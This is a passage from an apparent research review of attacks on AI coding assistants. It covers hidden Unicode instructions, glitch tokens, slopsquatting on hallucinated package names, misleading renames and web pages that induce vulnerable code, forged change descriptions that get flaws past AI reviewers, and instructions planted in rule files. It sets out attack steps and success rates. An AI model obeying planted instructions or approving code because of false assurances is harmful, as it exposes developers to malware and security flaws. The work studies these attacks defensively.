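Differences between the tasks probably explain much of the disagreement with Graves. Aiersilan and colleagues asked for a small addition to the answer, which a model could supply while still doing what the user wanted. Graves asked for a wrong answer in place of the right one. Aiersilan and colleagues also counted the phrase anywhere in the reply, while Graves did not count replies that contained both answers. An attack that aims to have an agent do its job and quietly add one line of code is closer to the set-up used by Aiersilan and colleagues.

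The classroom test was easier than an attack on a coding agent in that the hidden text was inside the user's own message, so the model had reason to treat it as the user's request. A coding agent would normally receive planted text from a file or a tool, which should have less authority than the user. When the researchers added a visible instruction to ignore any injected instructions, compliance with the hidden text fell from 18 of 18 trials to 2 of 17.

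Newer models also differ in how they respond. Claude Opus 5 read the hidden instruction, warned the user about it and did not follow it. GPT-5.6 Sol's reply showed no sign of the instruction, probably because OpenAI's software had removed the invisible characters before they reached the model.

### Why a product can behave differently from its model

Several programs handle a file's text before the model does, including the coding tool, the model provider's software and the tokeniser. If any of them removes the invisible characters, an attack that works on the model alone fails in the product.

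Graves suggests that GPT-5.2 almost never followed instructions hidden in tag characters because OpenAI's tokeniser handles those characters differently from Anthropic's. A simpler explanation is that the characters never reached the model, since Embrace The Red reported in 2025 that OpenAI strips them. If so, the filter worked, but the test didn't measure whether the model would have obeyed the instructions.

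Standard normalisation replaces variant forms of a character with a single form so that programs can compare text reliably, but it is not enough to remove hidden text. Rashidi's keyword filter normalised its input and still missed the message, because normalisation leaves tag characters unchanged. Even a stricter filter fails if it cleans only its own copy and passes the original to the model. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) therefore recommends comparing the raw and cleaned versions and raising an alert if cleaning has removed any characters.

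A product can also be more vulnerable than its model. Coding agents can usually run code, and in Graves's experiment, models decoded hidden text much more often when they could do so. Testing the model alone can therefore overestimate the danger in a tool that filters its input and underestimate it in one that doesn't.

### Invisible characters that confuse instead of command

Invisible characters can affect a model even if they carry no message. In *What You See Is Not Always What You Get*, Wen, Zhu and Chen (2024) gave models JavaScript programs with accurate descriptions and asked whether the two matched, so the correct answer was always yes. They then added invisible characters, changed the stored order of the text, inserted characters that a display would delete, or swapped in look-alike letters.

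A June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 answered every question correctly on clean code, but its accuracy fell to about 66% when an invisible character followed each character in the first fifth of the program. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 100% to below 3% with every type and amount of change tested.

Wen and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o detected the odd characters and rejected the code as a precaution. The experiment cannot confirm this, because a "no" could result from either suspicion or confusion. The difference matters for an AI code reviewer because a confused reviewer might approve an attack that a suspicious one would stop. All three models are now old, and the researchers did not test a coding tool.

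### Badly learned tokens in code

An attacker could also use glitch tokens, which are vocabulary entries that a model handles badly. The attacker could plant one in visible text by typing an ordinary-looking string, which the tool's tokeniser would turn into the glitch token. This makes glitch tokens more practical than attacks that require the text to be split into tokens in an unusual way. The attacker would still need to know which model the tool uses, because a token that causes trouble in one model may be harmless in another.

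Tang and colleagues gave five open-weight models unfinished functions in which a glitch token was the name of a variable or function. The models used the name correctly 52.6% of the time. A repair that supplied the same letters as different tokens raised this to 68.3%. The increase of about 16 points is a better measure of the harm from glitch tokens than the original failure rate, because some of these names may be difficult however the tokeniser splits them.

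The effect disappeared on HumanEval, a standard set of 164 programming problems. Across ten models, 124 of 1,640 attempts involved a glitch token. The repair changed the input in 101 of them but never changed the result. Glitch tokens therefore seem to matter much more when a task depends on the exact string than when they just appear somewhere in the problem.

Glitch tokens may also weaken refusals. When Tang and colleagues put them into harmful requests to three models, 23.4% of the answers were unsafe, compared with 6.1% after the repair. The requests came directly from the user, so this does not show that a glitch token in a repository would make an agent follow instructions from someone else.

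Neither these experiments nor the work on forged role markers used a real coding tool. A real agent might detect that it had misread a name when a search or test failed.

### What removing invisible characters breaks

Many invisible characters have legitimate uses, so the obvious defence against hidden text, deleting them all before the model receives a file, can also damage ordinary text. Zero-width joiners combine several emoji into one, and removing them turns a family emoji into a row of separate people. The flag emoji for Scotland, England and Wales contain invisible tag characters.

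Many Persian words contain a zero-width non-joiner, which keeps two letters apart that would otherwise connect. It commonly separates the present-tense prefix from the rest of a verb. Deleting it changes the shape of the letters and misspells the word. Graves warns of similar damage to Indic scripts. If a coding agent received text without these characters and saved it back to the file, an unrelated edit could introduce misspellings into a project's Persian menus.

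A narrower filter avoids most of this damage by looking for long runs of invisible characters. Embrace The Red built a scanner that gives a high-risk warning for more than ten tag characters in a row, while the Scottish flag emoji needs only six. A scan of two skill collections found mostly emoji, a few test cases for security scanners, and no hidden instructions. Invisible Unicode is rare in real READMEs. Hidden text there is more often in HTML comments, so even a perfect character filter would miss most of it.

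Another option is to keep the characters but make them visible. *Unvalidated Trust* recommends displaying them as readable codes and requiring approval when they appear near code. This preserves Persian text and emoji, but developers who work with such text daily would see many warnings about harmless characters and might learn to ignore them.

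## Measurements of invented package names

In slopsquatting, an attacker registers a package name that a model invented. Researchers call such an invention a package hallucination. Unlike hiding instructions in invisible characters, slopsquatting doesn't require the attacker to get text into a model's input.

### From an invented name to a malicious installation

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2025), in *Package Hallucinations*, describe an attack that works roughly as follows:

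1. The attacker asks a model many ordinary coding questions and collects the package names in its answers.
2. The attacker looks up each name in the registry and keeps those that nobody has registered.
3. The attacker publishes malware under one of these names, perhaps with convincing documentation.
4. A developer asks a similar question, and the model's answer contains the same name.
5. The developer or a coding agent runs the install command, and the registry delivers the attacker's package.
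6. The malicious code runs on the developer's machine.

Until the third step, the invented name is only a nuisance, because the install command fails. After that step, the command succeeds, and so does a check that the package exists.

The attack is cheap. Registering a package name is free, and neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) estimated that collecting roughly 200,000 answers from five models cost about $1,160.

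The word "slopsquatting" is a play on typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a misspelling of a popular package's name and waits for someone to make that typo. *Bayesian-Calibrated Detection of Hallucinated Package Imports in AI-Assisted Code* (2026) credits the term to Seth Larson of the Python Software Foundation and its spread to Andrew Nesbitt. *The Rise of Slopsquatting* (Gooding, April 2025), a post for the security company Socket, presented the term as new.

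The attack works only if the model repeats an invented name, so how often the same names recur matters more to an attacker than how often the model invents names overall.

### The 2024 baseline

Later work builds on *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference in 2025. The researchers tested 16 models. Half the prompts were popular questions from Stack Overflow, a help site for programmers, and a model wrote the other half from descriptions of popular packages. All 16 models wrote Python and 14 also wrote JavaScript, for a total of 576,000 code samples.

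The researchers could not always tell from code alone which packages it needed, so they collected names in three ways. They extracted install commands from the answers, asked each model which packages its code required, and asked it which packages would help with the original request. They counted a name as invented if it was missing from a January 2024 list of PyPI or npm packages.

The models gave 2.23 million package names, of which 19.7% did not exist. The nonexistent packages had 205,474 different names. The average rate of invented names was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones. The commercial average comes from only three models, all from OpenAI, of which GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%.

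Few of these names were simple misspellings. Only 13.4% of the Python names differed from a real package's name by one or two characters, and almost half differed by six or more. About 9% were the names of real JavaScript packages, which the models had used in Python code.

To test repetition, the researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name reappeared in all ten runs in 43% of cases, more than once in 58%, and never in 39%. In a separate test, blocking unlikely tokens did not reduce the rate of invented names. This suggests that an invented name is often a likely output of the model rather than an unlucky random choice.

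The repetition test repeated each prompt word for word, which makes an attack look easier than it is. Developers phrase the same problem differently, and the invented name may change with the wording. The attacker may also have to guess which model a developer uses, because 81% of the invented names were each produced by only one of the 16 models.

### Five models from 2025 and 2026

Churilov gave the same prompts to five newer models in April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, reports the share of package mentions that were invented, which is the measure Spracklen and colleagues used, and the share of answers that contained at least one invented name.

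| Model | Invented share of package mentions | Answers with an invented name | Refusals and answers without usable code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

GPT-5.4-mini has the worst result on the first measure and the best on the second, mainly because it gave no usable code for almost a third of the prompts. Answers without usable code cannot contain an invented package.

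The rates are close to those of the commercial models from 2024, and the open model, DeepSeek V3.2, now performs about as well as the others. The two studies are not fully comparable, because Churilov took names from install commands and import statements, while Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list packages. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the tested models may have seen them in training, which could have lowered their measured rates. Models released since the test may have different rates.

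The models studied in 2024 invented more package names in JavaScript than in Python, but all five newer models invented more in Python.

All five models invented the same 104 names, 88 for Python and 16 for JavaScript. An attacker who registered one of these names could reach users of any of the five models. However, outsiders cannot publish under four of the JavaScript names, which are in a namespace that belongs to the Ember project. PyPI also prohibits certain names, and its security team found that 41 of the names on an earlier version of Churilov's list were open to registration.

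### Why the first figures were too high

Earlier versions of Churilov's paper gave higher rates. The corrections in the fourth version lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

The largest error concerned import names. A Python package can be installed under one name and imported under another. For example, a developer installs the image library Pillow but writes "import PIL". The earlier versions looked up the imported name in a list of packages and counted correct code as a hallucination if the name was missing.

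The package lists also dated from 2025, so a package published between then and the test in April 2026 looked like an invention. For the fourth version, Churilov checked the live registries in two rounds at least 12 hours apart, with two methods for each registry. The creation dates showed whether a package had existed when the model named it.

Churilov's corrections reduced the count of mentions of invented names for Claude Haiku 4.5 from 1,394 to 1,098. Of the 296 removed, 189 were import names of real packages, 51 were names of packages that already existed, and 44 were names that no registry would accept. The rest were unclear cases and a spelling variant.

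The rates probably still contain some errors. The table that Churilov used to match import names to packages covers only about 1,157 common cases, so the method may still count rarer ones as invented. But it also misses some kinds of install command, which could make the rates too low.

### What to expect from 1,000 requests

Churilov counted 6,363 mentions of invented package names in 199,840 answers from the five models, or about 32 per 1,000 answers. Some answers contained more than one, so about 27 in every 1,000 contained at least one.

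The 104 names that all five models invent make up less than 5% of the 2,282 different inventions but account for 2,699 of the mentions, or 42%. At that rate, 13 or 14 of the 32 would be shared names. An average shared name appears once in about 7,700 requests, compared with once in about 119,000 for the others, so registering one shared name reaches as many answers as registering about 15 of the others.

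A mention of an invented package name does not always lead to an installation. Many mentions are import statements, which do not install anything by themselves. The developer may also notice the mistake or never run the code.

### Who registers the names

Churilov's list of shared names became public by accident on 30 April 2026 and stayed online until 7 November. This created a natural experiment in which Churilov could compare registrations of the published names with those of names that had never been public.

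Within about six months, someone had registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names (1.1%). These were 1 of the 104 published names and 24 of the 2,178 unpublished ones. The main comparison matched published names by frequency and length with unpublished names that four of the five models had invented. In this comparison, someone had registered none of the 87 published names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones.

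The experiment therefore found no sign that publication attracts registrations, but it could reliably detect only a large effect. It's also unclear how many potential attackers saw the list. Churilov knows of 20 downloads of the archive that contained it and one public copy of the repository.

Researchers and companies also reserve names to protect users, so a registration does not prove an attack. One of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Two others were empty, and Churilov did not inspect the contents of the remaining 22. The owner of the malicious package may not have got the name from a model. More than half of the 104 shared names are one character away from a real package's name, so an ordinary typosquatter could choose some of them too.

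The 1.1% of invented names that someone later registered counts each name once, however often models mention it. Multiplying it by the 32 invented mentions per 1,000 requests gives about 0.35, but this is not a valid estimate of how often models mention those names. Per 1,000 requests, models would mention the 25 registered names about 0.13 times if each had appeared only once in the whole test, or about 3.2 times if each were as common as an average shared name.

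The models also suggested at least 23 names that had been used for malware before the test. npm had replaced 13 of these packages with placeholders, and the other ten had disappeared from PyPI. These names are not pure inventions, because the packages once existed, but an attacker could exploit them in the same way if a registry allowed their reuse.

### Small models that run on a developer's own machine

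Churilov's results cover large hosted models, but many developers run smaller open models on their own computers. In *Harmless Yet Harmful*, Hsu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested four open models on the Python prompts from the 2024 study. They mainly studied skills that make a model invent more packages, but they also measured each model with an ordinary skill.

With the ordinary skill, the share of responses that contained an invented package varied with the set of prompts:

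- Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: 3.5–9.5%
- Qwen2.5-Coder-14B: 5.2–14.8%
- Gemma 3 12B: 8.9–15.0%
- Nemotron 3 Nano 30B: 35.6–50.2%

The corresponding range for Churilov's five models in Python is 3.9–5.9%. The best open model therefore comes close to the large hosted ones on some prompts. Size alone does not explain the differences, because the first and last models on the list have similar total parameter counts.

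In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) tested Llama 3.1 8B, with a larger Llama model as a fallback, on 300 prompts they wrote, including 105 designed to provoke invented package names. Their detector flagged 179 of the 823 package names in the answers, or 21.7%. About half of the flagged names were real packages that looked suspicious, for example because they had few maintainers. Only about 11% of all the names were missing from PyPI, and even this figure reflects unusually difficult prompts.

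The type of prompt made a large difference. After one retry, the smaller model still gave a flagged name on 73% of the most provocative prompts but on none of the data engineering tasks.

A model may also recommend a package that exists but is the wrong one. A developer who wants to extract tables from PDF files needs "tabula-py", but a model may recommend "tabula". Schipper (2026), in *Slopsquatting*, found that "tabula" is an unrelated tool for formatting text tables, last updated in 2012. Like inventing a name, this mistake leads developers to install a stranger's code.

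In the programming language Go, a package's name is usually a web address, often on GitHub. *Secure or Suspect?* (2025) tested small models, some compressed to use less memory, and found that more than half of the GitHub addresses the models produced did not exist. To exploit such an address, an attacker would need to control the GitHub account named in it, which is impossible if the account belongs to someone else.

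### Agents that can look up a name

The large studies tested models that answered from memory. A coding agent can search the web or query a registry, and if it tries to install a package that doesn't exist, it gets an error and can correct the name. Churilov left agents out of the replication and noted that such lookups might eliminate invented names.

Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus (2026), in *YUL*, show when agents use a registry and when they rely on memory. They gave 60 programming tasks to Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 and to OpenCode with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. In Python, JavaScript, Go and Rust, both agents mostly added packages with commands that consult the registry. For Java packages, Claude Code queried the registry in 24 of 30 runs and OpenCode in 14 of 30. GitHub Actions, a system for automating builds, has no command that consults a registry, and both agents always wrote its version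 numbers from memory.

The study measured outdated versions and gives no rate for invented names. Its tasks were also based on very popular packages, whose names models are likely to get right. The results do suggest that the risk is higher when an agent writes a package name directly into a project file than when it uses an install command.

In Hsu and colleagues' tests with an ordinary skill, Claude Code installed invented packages 3.3% of the time, and OpenCode and OpenHands did so about 1% of the time. The default model was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, so agents with stronger models may install invented packages less often.

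Park's *Slopsquatting*, a study for the security company Trend Micro, tested coding agents on 100 web development tasks. Some agents could search the web, and others checked packages against a live index. These measures reduced the risk of invented packages but did not eliminate it, according to TrendAI's summary of the research, also titled *Slopsquatting*.

The clearest evidence on web search concerns code repositories. When a developer asks an agent to download a GitHub project by name, the agent must also know which account owns it. In *Beware of Agentic Botnets*, Spira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) asked six models for the download command without web search. The models named the wrong owner 92% of the time for ten projects from 2025, but less than 1% for five famous older ones. In 27% of the answers about recent projects, the account did not exist, so an attacker could have registered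 it.

The researchers then tested Cursor's command-line agent, which can search the web. It chose the correct repository in 93.4% of cases when it searched first, but was wrong in 99.1% of cases when it did not. It skipped the search in about a third of the runs that produced an address.

Whether the agent searched depended partly on how the researchers phrased the request. With GPT-5.2, the agent almost always searched when they told it to download a project, but never when they asked it to print the download command. These rates do not apply directly to packages, because a package name is often easier to guess than the owner of a new repository. But they show that an agent that can search does not always do so, and the developer is protected only when it does.

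### Test registrations

Bar Lanyado, a security researcher, ran the best-known test before the word "slopsquatting" existed. He asked several models thousands of programming questions and found a Python package name that they repeatedly invented. Willison reports in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* that Lanyado published a harmless package under that name in January 2024. It had about 30,000 downloads in three months.

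This number does not mean that 30,000 people followed a model's advice. Security scanners and services that copy whole registries download new packages automatically, and a build server may download the same package many times a day. People could also have guessed the name without a model, because it closely resembled the correct command for installing a real command-line tool.

More convincing evidence from the test is that several large companies used or recommended the package, according to SecurityWeek. The security company Aikido reports that one of them, Alibaba, had copied the install command into the README of a public project. Anyone who followed those instructions would have installed whatever Lanyado had put in the package.

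In January 2026, Charlie Eriksen of the security company Aikido registered an invented npm package name, which combined the names of two real tools, to keep attackers from using it. *Slopsquatting Evolution* (2026), a blog post by the security company Xygeni, traces the name to a set of AI-written agent skills that nobody had reviewed. The name spread to 237 repositories as other developers copied the project, and agents were still trying to install the package every day. These repositories therefore repeat a single mistake, and an agent could find the name in their files without inventing it again.

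### The search for confirmed victims

Published reports describe malicious packages and one near miss, but none identifies a victim whose infection began with a package name a model invented.

Xygeni's *Slopsquatting Attacks* describes a malicious npm package that language models name in place of a real code-checking tool. Xygeni reports that the package had about 233 weekly downloads in early 2026, after npm had placed it under a security hold. The downloads show continuing demand for the name, though some may come from automated systems. Because they happened after the hold, they are poor evidence of how many people the malware infected.

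A larger campaign in August 2026 placed almost 800 malicious packages on npm in 48 hours. Loupia (2026) presents it as an attack that exploited AI hallucinations in *Près de 800 paquets npm malveillants exploitent les hallucinations des IA*. The packages had plausible names, but that does not show that the attackers got them from a model. The case would be stronger with evidence that models had suggested the names before the attackers registered them.

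*Nearly one in five packages an AI names do not exist* (Churchill, 2026) gives a secondhand account of a near miss at the software company Softjourn. A coding agent recommended a package that did not come from any genuine project, and an attacker had already registered the name and added malicious code. Softjourn requires its engineers to check every package an AI tool recommends. The engineer found that the project was only a few days old and had almost no downloads, and did not install it.

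## Experiments with ordinary code that misleads a model

An attacker can influence a coding tool with text that contains no instructions and no invisible characters. Researchers have tested this on models that write code after reading a file or web page an attacker has changed, and on models that review flawed code accompanied by a reassuring description.

### A renamed variable in a shared file

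Štorek and colleagues presented cross-origin context poisoning (XOXO) at ACL 2026, a conference on language processing. The attack has four steps:

1. A contributor who can change a project's code renames a variable or function in a shared file. The program behaves as before.
2. A colleague downloads the change and asks an assistant to write something new.
3. The assistant adds the shared file to the model's context automatically.
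4. The new name leads the model to write flawed code, which the colleague accepts.

The contributor's own change contains no flaw for a reviewer to find. A harmless example shows why:

```
def total_price(prices):
    subtotal = sum(prices)
    return subtotal * 1.2
```

Suppose the contributor renames "subtotal" to "net_sum" on both lines. The function still returns the same result for every list of prices, so it passes the same tests, and a security scanner has no new operation to flag. A rename that misleads a model can look just as ordinary, because its effect depends on how that model responds to the name.

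In the demonstration on GitHub Copilot, the shared file belonged to a web application and contained a setting that controlled database queries. When the setting had its original name, Copilot wrote a search function that kept the visitor's text separate from the database command. After the researchers removed one word from the name, Copilot put the text directly into the command, which allows SQL injection. This happened consistently over several sessions, even when the setting was in a different file. Copilot's filter for vulnerable code did not stop it.

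To prepare such an attack, the contributor needs to know which assistant the colleague uses and predict what the colleague will ask for. The contributor can then experiment on a private copy of the project. Developers are unlikely to notice the poisoned context. Štorek and colleagues surveyed seven assistants, including Copilot, Cursor and Tabnine, and found that all of them gathered context automatically and none let developers view, limit or log it.

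### Searching for a rename that works

Most renames have no useful effect, so the attacker needs a way to search for ones that do. Renames that lower the model's confidence tend to reinforce each other, and the attacker can use this to guide the search. For example, if the average log-probability of the output tokens is −0.10, and one rename lowers it to −0.12 and another to −0.15, both renames together will usually lower it to −0.15 or less.

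To test this, the researchers sampled pairs of renames that each lowered a model's confidence. They compared the confidence after applying both renames with the lower of the two confidences after applying each one alone. Applying both lowered confidence further on average, with p-values below 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. These values are strong evidence that the tendency exists, but they do not measure its size.

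Using this tendency to choose combinations raised the success rate on ordinary programming problems by only 8.8 percentage points at most, compared with trying single renames at random. So most of the attack's success comes from models' sensitivity to individual names.

### Results on eight models

Štorek and colleagues gave each model a programming problem with three solved problems as context, and the search changed names in that context. On HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which contain 164 and 378 short Python problems, the attack succeeded if a previously correct answer now failed at least one test. On CWEval-Python, which contains security-related tasks, the attack succeeded if the new answer passed every functional test but failed a security test.

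| Model | HumanEval+ | MBPP+ | CWEval-Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 (single renames only) | 92.0% | 98.4% | 40.0% |
| GPT 4.1 | 81.8% | 40.7% | 50.0% |
| Codestral 22B | 78.7% | 99.4% | 62.6% |
| DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | 90.7% | 99.9% | 66.7% |
| DeepSeek Coder 33B | 85.7% | 96.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.1% | 99.9% | 54.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 7B | 76.0% | 84.5% | 55.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 50.6% | 75.4% | 27.7% |

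On average, the search found at least one change that caused a bug about 84% of the time and at least one that caused a security flaw 52% of the time. Any single rename is much less likely to cause a flaw. The search took an average of 20 to 501 queries per problem to cause a bug and roughly 3,000 to 6,000 to cause a security flaw.

The security results also come from few tasks. Before the attack, the models passed 36–52% of the tasks, and every score was a multiple of 4%, which fits a set of 25 tasks. Each success rate in the last column therefore covers only about 9 to 13 tasks.

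Some features of the experiment probably made the attack easier than it would be in practice. The prompt told the models to copy the naming and style of the surrounding code. The search also tuned each change to one exact prompt, whereas a developer might word the request differently or have other files open. The Copilot demonstration suggests that some renames still work despite such differences, but Štorek and colleagues acknowledge that this is not guaranteed.

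The main tests used a temperature of zero, which removes most randomness from a model's output. At a temperature of 1, the attack's success rate on HumanEval+ against the largest Qwen model rose from about 51% to nearly 100%. Random output contains some errors even without a rename, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of the names alone.

All eight models are now old, and the newest, GPT 4.1, dates from April 2025. In both model families tested at two sizes, the larger model resisted the misleading code better on the ordinary programming problems. Current models might therefore resist it better too, but these results cannot confirm that.

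The researchers also retrained three small models on examples of misleading renames to test whether training could prevent the attack, but it still succeeded at least 87% of the time. These models only classified C functions as flawed or sound, so the result is weak evidence about training a modern model that writes code. Another possible defence is to remove descriptive names before the model reads the code, but models use those names to understand what the code is for.

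### Web pages with a correct answer

Assistants that search the web give attackers another way to influence the context. *Inducing Vulnerable Code Generation in LLM Coding Assistants* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such attack, called HACKODE. The attacker posts a correct solution to an unanswered programming question and adds a short string to a comment in the code. An assistant that consults the page may then write almost the same program but with a small flaw, such as omitting a validation check or copying one more item than the available memory can hold.

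The posted code works, but the comment contains a string of about 33 tokens that looks meaningless. An automated search builds this string by changing tokens until the flawed answer becomes likely. The search starts with a string that includes the difference between the correct and the flawed code, so the finished comment may still contain clues to the flaw.

HACKODE's success rate on Mistral-7b fell from 80% to 11.4% when the researchers put the string in variable names instead of a comment. This is consistent with the XOXO results, because a HACKODE attack has to produce one chosen flaw, while any flaw counts as a success for XOXO.

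Zeng and colleagues tested 35 questions from Stack Overflow on four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters, including Llama 2 and CodeLlama. The attack, which uses a specially built string, succeeded in 84.3% of cases on average. With new wordings of the question and prompt, the successful strings worked 58% of the time. Building a string requires a copy of the model, and the researchers did not test closed models. The four models are several generations old.

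The researchers also tried the attack on an assistant built with ChatChat, an open-source application that can search Stack Overflow. To avoid publishing harmful pages, they directed the assistant to pages on their own machine. The reported success rates were 82.1% with Mistral-7b and 69.7% with CodeLlama-7b. These rates match 23 of the 28 strings that had earlier worked on Mistral-7b and 23 of the 33 that had worked on CodeLlama-7b. Counting the earlier failures as well, the attack worked on about 66% of the 35 questions with each model. The test shows that a poisoned page can affect a complete application, but it does not measure how often an assistant would find and choose such a page on the open web.

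### How a description changes a security review

Code review tools usually receive the code along with a change's title, description and commit messages (notes on each saved change), all written by the contributor. The way this text presents the code can change a model's verdict even when the code is the same, an effect called framing.

In *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026), Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues gave six models 247 files with a known flaw and 250 fixed files. They compared a neutral prompt with one that claimed the code did not contain that type of flaw.

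| Model | Flawed files flagged, neutral prompt | Flawed files flagged, false assurance | Fixed files flagged, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 97.2% | 3.6% | 96.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.4% | 8.5% | 68.4% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.8% | 53.8% | 95.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.4% | 75.5% | 95.7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.5% | 79.4% | 92.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.7% | 88.8% | 88.0% |

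The drop for Claude Opus 4.5 was not statistically significant. The last column shows that the models flagged most files whether or not they contained the known flaw, although some of these warnings were about other real bugs. For every model except Opus 4.5, most warnings about flawed files named the wrong problem. Many of the warnings that the assurance removed were therefore indiscriminate.

*Words Speak Louder Than Code* (Shahriar, Cai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect in newer models. One prompt stressed that recognising safe code avoids delays, and another that a missed flaw could lead to a security breach. On C and C++ code, the detection rate was higher with the second prompt by 21.5 percentage points for GPT 5.2, 19.9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 13.6 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Across all eight models tested, most of the gap came from the reassuring prompt, which lowered detection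 by an average of 25 points compared with a neutral one. All three commercial models now have successors.

An earlier verdict on the code affected the models less consistently. Claude Sonnet 4.6's detection rate was 28 points higher when the prompt described the code as already marked vulnerable than when it described it as marked safe. GPT 5.2's rate was 9 points lower. The author's reputation affected the five open models but had little overall effect on the three commercial ones.

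Wherever detection rose, false alarms rose by almost the same amount. About half of the flagged functions were sound, as were half of all functions in the set. The wording therefore changed how readily the models flagged code but had almost no effect on their ability to tell flawed code from sound code.

In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave models notes in the style of an automated code checker. Some notes falsely claimed that a necessary check existed, and others that it was missing. Compared with true notes about the same operations, the false assurances lowered detection by up to 19 points, while the false alarms never significantly reduced accuracy. Models often looked for a check that was reported missing and found it, but they gave less scrutiny to claims that a check existed.

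The same asymmetry appeared in seven more models. The researchers also had a model check each note separately, then showed it the notes it had refuted. This raised one model's accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but a second model's gain was smaller and not statistically significant.

Evidence conflicts on whether comments in code can mislead a model. Liu and Gao cite *ALIBI*, in which false safety claims in comments helped flawed code evade detection. They also cite work by Thornton that found no significant effect on leading models in a set of 100 samples.

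### From a biased prompt to a review tool

In practice, a contributor can't change the AI reviewer's prompt but can write the description of a code change. Shahriar and colleagues simulated a review tool and gave it a trusted author's name, a remark about the harm done by false alarms and a list of passed checks, all forged. The models then dismissed as safe some flaws they had detected without this material. The share ranged from 15.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 97.2% for LLaMA 3.3, with GPT 5.2 at 33.1% and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 45.5%.

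A warning in the prompt that the surrounding text might be misleading reduced these two figures to 8.9% and 5.9%, but Claude's rate rose to 24.6%. The attacker in this scenario needs permission to change the project and a way to forge an author's identity.

Alexopoulos and colleagues tested real review tools, Claude Code and CodeRabbit, on private copies of 20 open-source projects. They reversed the fixes for 33 known security flaws and submitted each reversal as a proposed change. When the changes had plain descriptions, the tools accepted only four, three of them because of a bug in CodeRabbit.

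Fixed templates that appealed to authority or claimed the code was correct did not reliably help. They sometimes backfired, because the tools detected that the description contradicted the code or treated the claims as a sign of manipulation. The researchers then had a model write a tailored description and revise it after each rejection. After up to ten revisions, 32 of the 33 changes had passed. Four had passed without persuasion, so the attack reversed 28 of 29 rejections.

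The accepted descriptions gave detailed but false technical arguments. One included a supposed mathematical proof that users could not gain unauthorised access. In another case, CodeRabbit searched for certain text to confirm that a protection existed. A code comment contained that text, so the tool accepted code that lacked the protection.

When the researchers reran the review of each accepted change five more times, Claude Code approved it again in 76% of reruns and CodeRabbit in 66%. But the attacker could practise on a copy of the review system, at less than $2 per attempt, and submit only the version that passed. The tools used models from early 2026 or before, so the success rate may be different now.

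Removing the description restored detection in 16 of the 32 accepted cases. Removing commit messages and comments as well restored it in another 12. The remaining four were the changes that had passed with a plain description.

### Whether tests and reviewers would catch the flaw

A flawed suggestion causes harm only if it gets through testing and review, which the XOXO experiments measured only in part. A security flaw counted as a success only if the code passed every functional test, so those tests missed all the flaws that were counted. The benchmark's security tests caught all of them, but many projects may have no equivalent tests.

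Ordinary bugs are easier to catch, and every bug counted in the experiment failed at least one test. But for 49% of the HumanEval+ tasks, at least one of the eight models produced a flawed answer that passed more than 90% of the tests. A project with fewer tests could miss such a bug.

The flaws can also be hard to see. In one case, GPT 4.1 had to write a function that redirected visitors only to addresses within a given domain. The safe version checked for a dot before the domain name. After a name in an unrelated function was changed, the model left out the dot, so an attacker's domain that ended in the same letters would pass the check.

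None of these studies tested human reviewers. Alexopoulos and colleagues expect their artificial descriptions to make people suspicious. Reviewers might also question some of the XOXO renames, because the search took replacement names from other projects. In one example, it renamed a function that writes a welcome message to something about configured targets. Štorek and colleagues judged how natural the changes were using an automatic similarity score and counts of changed names, but these don't measure whether a reviewer would accept the changes.

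None of the studies followed a poisoned suggestion through a project's tests, an AI review and a human review. In an XOXO attack, the victim submits the flawed code and would describe it sincerely. The experiments with review tools used descriptions that an attacker had written to persuade, so they do not show how often a tool would catch a flaw that the submitter did not know about.

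## Experiments on coding agents with planted instructions

An attacker can use a planted instruction to request any action the agent can take, from searching a disk for passwords to installing a package, whereas a misleading variable name can only push a model towards worse code. Researchers have planted instructions in rule files, tool descriptions, skills, issues and error messages, then recorded what coding agents did on test machines.

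### AIShellJack: commands planted in a rule file

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Your AI, My Shell*, built a test system called AIShellJack and used it on Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They took five rule files from a popular public collection and paired each with a real project. Each test had four steps:

1. The system put one planted instruction into the rule file and opened the project in the editor.
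2. It asked the agent to refactor (reorganise) the code according to the rules.
3. It gave the agent up to three minutes and logged every command.
4. A program compared the log with the command the attacker wanted.

The 314 planted instructions covered 70 techniques from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. Liu and colleagues adapted the instructions from a library of tests for security software and removed openly hostile words such as "steal". Most of the instructions described an action and left the agent to work out the command.

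When Cursor chose the model automatically, the attack success rate ranged from 66.9% to 84.1% across the five projects. On the TypeScript project, the researchers also compared tools and models:

| Tool and model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Cursor, automatic choice of model | 83.4% |
| Cursor, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% in the text, 73.9% in a table |
| Cursor, Claude Sonnet 4 | 69.1% |
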